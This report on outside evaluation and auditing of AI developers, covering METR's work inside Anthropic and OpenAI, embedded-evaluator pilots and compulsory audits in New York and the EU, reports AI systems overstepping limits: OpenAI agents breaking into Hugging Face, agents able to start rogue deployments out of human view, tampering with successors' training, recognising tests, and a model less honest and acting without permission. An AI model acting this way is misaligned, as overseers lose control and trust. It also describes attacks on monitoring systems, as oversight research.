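- **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
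- **Access:** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors can see.

The ban on other business could matter a lot as large consulting firms enter the field. Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, would need to show that it does no other significant business with the company.

Of the letter's demands, secure funding would do the most for evaluators' independence, since it would reduce the penalty for a strict report. But the letter doesn't say where the money should come from. It also leaves developers free to choose their evaluators and pay them a fixed fee, and doesn't mention jobs that evaluators might take later. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory. If they do, funding will become a more pressing problem, because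 donations could hardly pay for all those audits.

### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

A regulator could charge every frontier developer a levy and pay auditors from the pool, much as the Gujarat researchers paid them from funds raised for the study. American public companies already pay a levy for the board that oversees their auditors, though they still pay the auditors directly. An AI levy would need a law and an official to set the auditors' fees. If the fees were too low, auditors would skimp on the work, as they did in Gujarat.

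A levy would do little if the developer could still pick a friendly auditor, so a third party probably needs to assign the auditor too. But the developer would then have to open its most sensitive systems to people it hadn't chosen, and a random draw could send biologists to examine computer security. With only a handful of qualified auditors, the same ones would also keep returning. An official could instead choose from a list of auditors with the right skills and let the company object only on stated security grounds, though companies would then have reason to lobby that official.

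Insurers have a good reason to pay for honest audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer cares mainly about harm it would have to pay for, and a policy normally has an upper limit, so it would have little reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe far beyond that limit. It might also keep the findings private. Audits paid for by insurers wouldn't be entirely independent of the small AI safety community either, since Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also sits on METR's board.

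Paying auditors with government money removes the commercial pressure but exposes them to political pressure. An administration that dislikes effective altruists could stop paying evaluators with links to them, and one that wants faster AI development might not want to hear bad news. Money from several governments would make an evaluator less vulnerable to this pressure, and METR already receives some from Britain and the European Union.

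A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a company soon after they had assessed it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a limited version, which bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would deal with the job talks at METR, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career in a field where companies pay far more than non-profits. A ban of six months or a year, with the evaluator's salary paid throughout, seems a reasonable compromise.

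Fixed terms protect an auditor if the company cannot end them early. An auditor with a guaranteed four-year contract and no chance of renewal would lose no business from that client by writing a strict report. But the auditor might still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next client, which may be why Gujarat's three-year limit did so little good. Changing auditors also loses knowledge, since a new team has to learn how the company works. Three former heads of the SEC supported a rule that would have forced American companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt it.

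Several evaluators can expose each other's mistakes, and a company would find it awkward to expel one while the others were watching. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. But if each group examines a different subject, nobody checks anybody else's work. Evaluators who share donors and friends may also share blind spots. A company with several evaluators can also highlight the most favourable report, unless all of them have the right to publish.

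Re-checking may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to try first. A foundation could pay a second team, with different donors, to repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and publish any differences. This would require no new law, but the developer would have to give the second team access.

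## What have outside evaluators found inside AI companies?

In October 2025, METR could read drafts of an Anthropic risk report and ask key employees questions. A year later, six METR employees were working inside the company. METR learned more as its access grew, but could not always share what it learned.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's summer 2025 report argued that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. It also received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with staff. It already had results for several Claude models on software tasks, though it hadn't collected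 them for this review. A reviewer with this kind of access can find flaws in a company's argument but mostly has to trust the company's answers.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and a version it received on 3 March. In the later review, METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but reasoned weakly in several places. The main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was, meaning roughly how likely the tests were to detect a misaligned model.

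METR was harsher in May about Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

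The miscount is small, but it remained in the report after Anthropic's own staff reviewed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists that internal review among the private documents METR received. Either the internal reviewers missed the error or nobody corrected it.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also pointed out that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. From August, METR investigated that possibility inside the company.

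METR (2026) had much less to work with when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, shortly before the model's release. It had ten business days to test the model with its written reasoning visible. METR ran only a few tests and relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

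In October, when Anthropic announced much deeper access, one METR team was still working under an older agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report using only the internal version of that report. They made small changes to their wording after Anthropic commented.

### Internal models at four companies

METR also assessed four companies at once, independently of any product release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was progressing. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

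METR examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could carry out), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let an attempt succeed).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they did not have the means to make one highly robust against the company's security and monitoring. METR expected the second conclusion to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

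This conclusion was more worrying than any that outsiders had previously been able to publish about models the public couldn't use. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. As a courtesy, METR showed the companies a draft of the public report a week before it came out.

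The companies kept other forms of control. Any of them could have left the exercise before approving the release of its information, without readers being told. If a company with alarming results had done so, the published findings would have looked more reassuring. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

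METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It contested relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore fairly good evidence about the state of the industry in early 2026, but it does not identify which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

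METR got more definite results from the narrower task of attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses.

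These are the clearest cases of outsiders finding something that a company's staff had missed. It took one or two people three weeks each time, so there are probably more weaknesses to find. The results also matter for the *Frontier Risk Report*, because the opportunity for a rogue deployment depends largely on whether the monitoring works.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the case for earlier testing

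In July 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Late that month, METR published proposals for how independent researchers should investigate such incidents. The proposals cover which questions the researchers should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the break-in and on similar risks across the industry.

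Investigating an incident is easier in one respect than reviewing a risk report, because everyone already agrees that something went wrong. The investigators know which logs to ask for. But they start after the damage is done, and they may learn little from one failure about the next.

Apollo Research used the Hugging Face break-in to argue that outside evaluators have been testing models too late. Until recently, evaluators mostly examined the final version shortly before release. According to Apollo, the problem behind the break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

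Apollo gives several reasons why this could happen again. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, and during that time a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. A tester who receives only a finished model can't examine any of this, and can't easily tell whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

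Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from longer and deeper engagements, but its argument is convincing for risks that arise inside a company. The argument is less relevant to misuse by customers, because finding out whether criminals can get help from the public product still requires testing that product with the filters customers will face.

### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

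The fullest test of deeper access so far is METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build better models might progress too fast for its safety work, or anyone outside it, to keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews.

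Anthropic let METR see figures on the stages of training, the computing power it used, the scores of unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. No other outside evaluator is known to have seen as much of a frontier developer's research data.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

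The statistical range around this estimate is 1.5 to 2.8. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain this gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. A multiple of 1.3 would mean about four extra months of progress per year of research, while 3 would mean two extra years.

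METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this judgement very uncertain. Other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

News coverage omitted much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a news story, but it leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

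### The private and public versions of the August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

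According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. But members of the public who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have assumed that the company was fairly sure of this, and the private version shows that it wasn't.

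The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. In its companion review of the August report, METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed this threshold. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so the disagreement was only about whether a warning was due. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

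### What readers could check for themselves

METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that best informed them. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

An outside reader can still check a fair amount. METR's method and alternative calculations are public, as is a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A sceptic can argue that 1.4 is a better estimate than 1.9, or that benchmark scores are a poor measure of research progress. Anyone with access to Anthropic's released models can also repeat many of the benchmark tests.

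That reader would find it harder to confirm the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone fit a steady rate of progress with a single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models. The scores of unreleased models make this explanation much less plausible, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Readers can see how these scores affect the trend, but they can't test the unreleased models themselves.

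The public also can't check what may be the most important judgement, whether the acceleration will continue, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Research might slow down, for example, if the company ran short of computing power or if further improvements became harder to find.

Trusting METR to be honest doesn't fully settle how to interpret the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another competent team might read the same evidence differently. Outside economists or computer scientists could join a dispute over a benchmark calculation, but only METR and Anthropic can take part in a dispute over this evidence.

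Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She added that Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off.

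Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than most. If the redacted material explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help rivals do what METR was worried about. But that is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from a parliamentary committee. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

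A second evaluator could also examine the same data in confidence, without first seeing METR's answer. The public would then at least learn whether the two teams agreed. The evaluator could be Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic about taking on such a role, or another group. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

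Each additional outside evaluator adds some risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies by the time METR's assessment came out. Dario Amodei made the first promise in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the passage SE Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

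Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed many people in the field. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commits them to far less than Amodei or Altman offered, because a company could keep the pledge while giving an evaluator only the access customers have.

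Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR could publish its conclusions on safety without a company veto. Anthropic kept the right to require certain narrow redactions. The November assessment shows that redactions can be narrow in purpose and still remove most of the evidence.

The arrangement comes close to meeting Amodei's pledge on access, but it is too early to say whether the evaluators' job will match what he promised. METR's November work covered the speed of research and one section of a risk report. Amodei had also promised that evaluators would verify everyday safety practices and report incidents.

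### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed a separate scope with each. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.

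METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a further assessment of the monitors.

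The evaluator Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December and assesses the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the project, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

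Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but a specialist who helps the company fix problems is closer to its second line of control than to an external auditor.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Terms of publication |
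|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose them. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for a delay. |
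| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests | Editorial control, but no published results about internal-only models. OpenAI may request redactions. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some public findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers. |

Transluce's terms let it examine models that OpenAI uses only internally but not publish results about them, which conflicts with the purpose of working inside a company. If Transluce found in one of these models the kind of fault that Apollo associates with the Hugging Face break-in, it could not mention the fault in its public report. The board's safety committee will receive the complete findings, so for these models Transluce will work much like an internal auditor, who can warn the directors but not the public.

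### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce, one of OpenAI's partners, writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and critics agree. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Apollo also faces limits on which employees it may talk to and how it may use what they say.

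OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

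Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing good evaluators and useful subjects when nobody was forcing it to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement, but not Altman's pledge, which it didn't mention. His reading is fair. Apollo and METR will see training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see, which addresses much of Apollo's complaint about late testing, but six weeks with selected tests is not employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

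The narrow scopes also create the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, because the company decides in advance where the evaluator may look. An evaluator who can read staff messages and talk to employees informally may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope. Von Arx similarly says that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI has four organisations looking at overlapping questions. Apollo and METR will both study misbehaviour during training and whether OpenAI's monitors catch it. If they disagree, readers will have some reason to doubt one of them. At Anthropic, METR has much wider access, but it was the only outside group to examine the acceleration of research.

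### What the companies' own staff had missed, softened or already found

Outside evaluators have been most useful at catching faults in a company's defences and arguments. The attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI revealed weaknesses the companies hadn't known about. METR caught the miscounted survey answer after an internal review, and it noticed that Anthropic had addressed full automation but neglected the large speed-up that might come first. It is hard to know how many similar faults internal staff corrected before METR arrived, since nobody publishes those.

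Anthropic's staff already had the main finding on the speed of research, since their private estimate was close to METR's, but the company softened the finding when it wrote for the public. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR publicly put the figure near two under its own name and said that the early warning threshold might already have been crossed, neither of which a reader would have learned from the August report alone.

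Anthropic's staff do not always soften bad news. In the same August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed a serious failure in its protections against biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Anthropic had introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon, but the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026.

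METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports during those eleven months. Both were about sabotage, so the biology filters were outside its task.

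## What happened where AI audits became compulsory?

METR and the other evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. In contrast, New York City law requires employers that use certain hiring software to hire an outside auditor every year, and European Union law requires the same of the largest online platforms. Neither law is about frontier models, but together they give the best evidence so far of what companies, auditors and regulators do once an algorithm audit is compulsory.

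### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

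Most of the audit is arithmetic. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selected. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share who scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by that of the most successful group to get its impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

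American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well lose a discrimination case under another law.

The calculation also relies on applicants stating their sex and race, and many don't. The example could include another 25 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 125 women, a rate of 0.32, and the impact ratio falls to 0.64. If they were all women whom it selected, the rate is 65 of 125, or 0.52, and the ratio rises to 1.04. So an auditor who reports 0.8 might be describing a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule or one that slightly favours women.

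Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits. They collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83 per cent lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Where auditors disclosed the number of such applicants, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it puts all of these applicants in the same group. But even if they resembled the applicants whose sex and race were known, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

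### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tools (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Only 11 had posted both. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

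The low count, 18 out of 391, may not mean mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers using identical software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

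An employer without a published audit might therefore not use a hiring tool, might have concluded that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count only the employers that comply. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One firm had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that did not make any tool fairer.

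Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

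An employer might save money by hiding a bad result, because publishing a low ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, and the employer pays it only if the city notices.

Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger and later collection and found that 53 per cent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because a single report contains dozens of ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, so a few low ratios could easily be spread across half the reports.

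### Audits that followed the rules and told readers little

Some auditors tested tools on invented data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this "test data" where an employer has too little data of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show whether the tool discriminated.

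The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool might treat women fairly at one company and badly at another, and the pooled figure would hide the difference. Readers of a posted audit often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted it.

An impact ratio divides each group's result by that of the most successful group, so it should not exceed 1. But 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Their disagreement over a simple division set out in city rules suggests that auditors will need much more detailed instructions for anything as complicated as a test for dangerous capabilities.

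Limited access also weakened the audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from software vendors, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the vendor's training data or how the model works. The city has power over local employers but little over vendors based elsewhere. A frontier developer builds its own models, so limited access to vendors' systems would matter less in an audit of Anthropic than in an audit of a bank that uses Claude.

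### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints to find offenders. It received two complaints in the period the New York State Comptroller reviewed, Hoodline (2026) reports. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used. Those who did suspect something had trouble reaching the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

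For the Comptroller's December 2025 review, staff also read 32 companies' published audits that the department had already checked. They found at least 17 potential problems, while the department had found one. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available. Some of the 17 might turn out not to be real problems, but the gap is too large for minor differences in interpretation to explain. It shows that making companies publish audits achieves little if the official who reads them doesn't know what to look for.

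The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a bigger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025, so employers may only now be starting to take the penalties seriously.

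### The yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent auditor, at least once a year, to assess whether they comply with all their duties under the Act. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the auditor must give a clear opinion. The platform must verify beforehand that the auditor is capable and independent, and must give the auditor access to its relevant data and premises. The European Commission expected the published reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny".

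These audits are much more ambitious than New York's. Some duties are easy to check, such as whether a platform publishes an archive of its advertisements. Others require judgement, above all the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to children and to elections. To judge whether a platform has done enough about the risks of its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), an auditor has to decide what "enough" means. Auditors of a frontier developer's risk report face a similar problem.

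Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, did most of the audits. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the auditors left gaps in their coverage and were reluctant to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those of recommender systems. Some reports disclosed the benchmarks used to judge compliance, which the platforms themselves had defined. An external auditor who accepts a company's benchmarks can check little more than an internal auditor who judges a product by the company's own principles.

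Auditors also held back from drawing conclusions where the Commission had an open investigation. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that these investigations still limited overall conclusions in the second year. The caution is understandable, because an accounting firm doesn't want to declare a platform lawful shortly before the Commission fines it, or unlawful while the platform is defending itself. But the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so auditors gave the least help on the questions readers most needed answered.

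FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, was bolder than the other auditors. It audited the social network X and gave negative opinions on matters that the Commission was investigating, including how X managed systemic risks. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as a break with the norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry coalition. X was the only platform that had a different auditor for the next round.

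X may have changed auditors for other reasons, such as cost. But an auditor deciding how strict to be will have noticed that the firm that lost the work was known for criticising its client. The Act lets a company choose and replace its own auditor, so it leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

The opinions became more favourable in the second year. KPMG's analysis gives these shares:

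| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, and it may be right, since platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors found. But the figures would look the same if auditors had become more lenient, or if much of the change came from X's switch of auditor. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without independently re-checking a sample of the audit opinions. In January 2026, after two rounds of audits, Solarova and Pecher (2026) wrote that little was still known about whether the audits were effective in ensuring compliance.

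### What the EU's AI Act requires

Europe's main law on AI, the AI Act, often lets companies assess their own systems. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Before such a system goes on the market, either the company that made it or an outside body must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

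In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. Alternatively, the provider pays for an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. The notified body examines the same documents, can ask for further tests, and issues a certificate that it can later withdraw.

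The route depends on the kind of system:

- For most stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied official European standards or specifications.
- For AI inside a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, the rules for that product decide. Riskier products often need a notified body.

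An employer in New York must therefore get an outside audit of a hiring tool every year, while a company that sells the same tool in Europe will be able to approve it on its own. The European provider will have to prove far more, because the Act sets requirements for the tool itself, and officials can later demand the documents. Either law could fail in practice, since nobody in New York has to fix the problems that an auditor reports, and a European provider may wrongly conclude that its tool meets the requirements.

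None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). New York's experience with a simple ratio suggests that setting standards first makes sense, but the delay also gives companies more years to sell high-risk systems with no assessment under the Act.

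Frontier models fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Under the Act, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. The duty to involve outsiders comes from the code of practice, which is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, according to the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies in some other way.

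A developer that does sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, which apply if the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The first exception saves evaluators from repeating a full assessment for a trivial update. However, developers show that two models are similar partly through benchmark scores, which can miss changes in behaviour. OpenAI's staff rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. A test of coding or biology might not detect either change.

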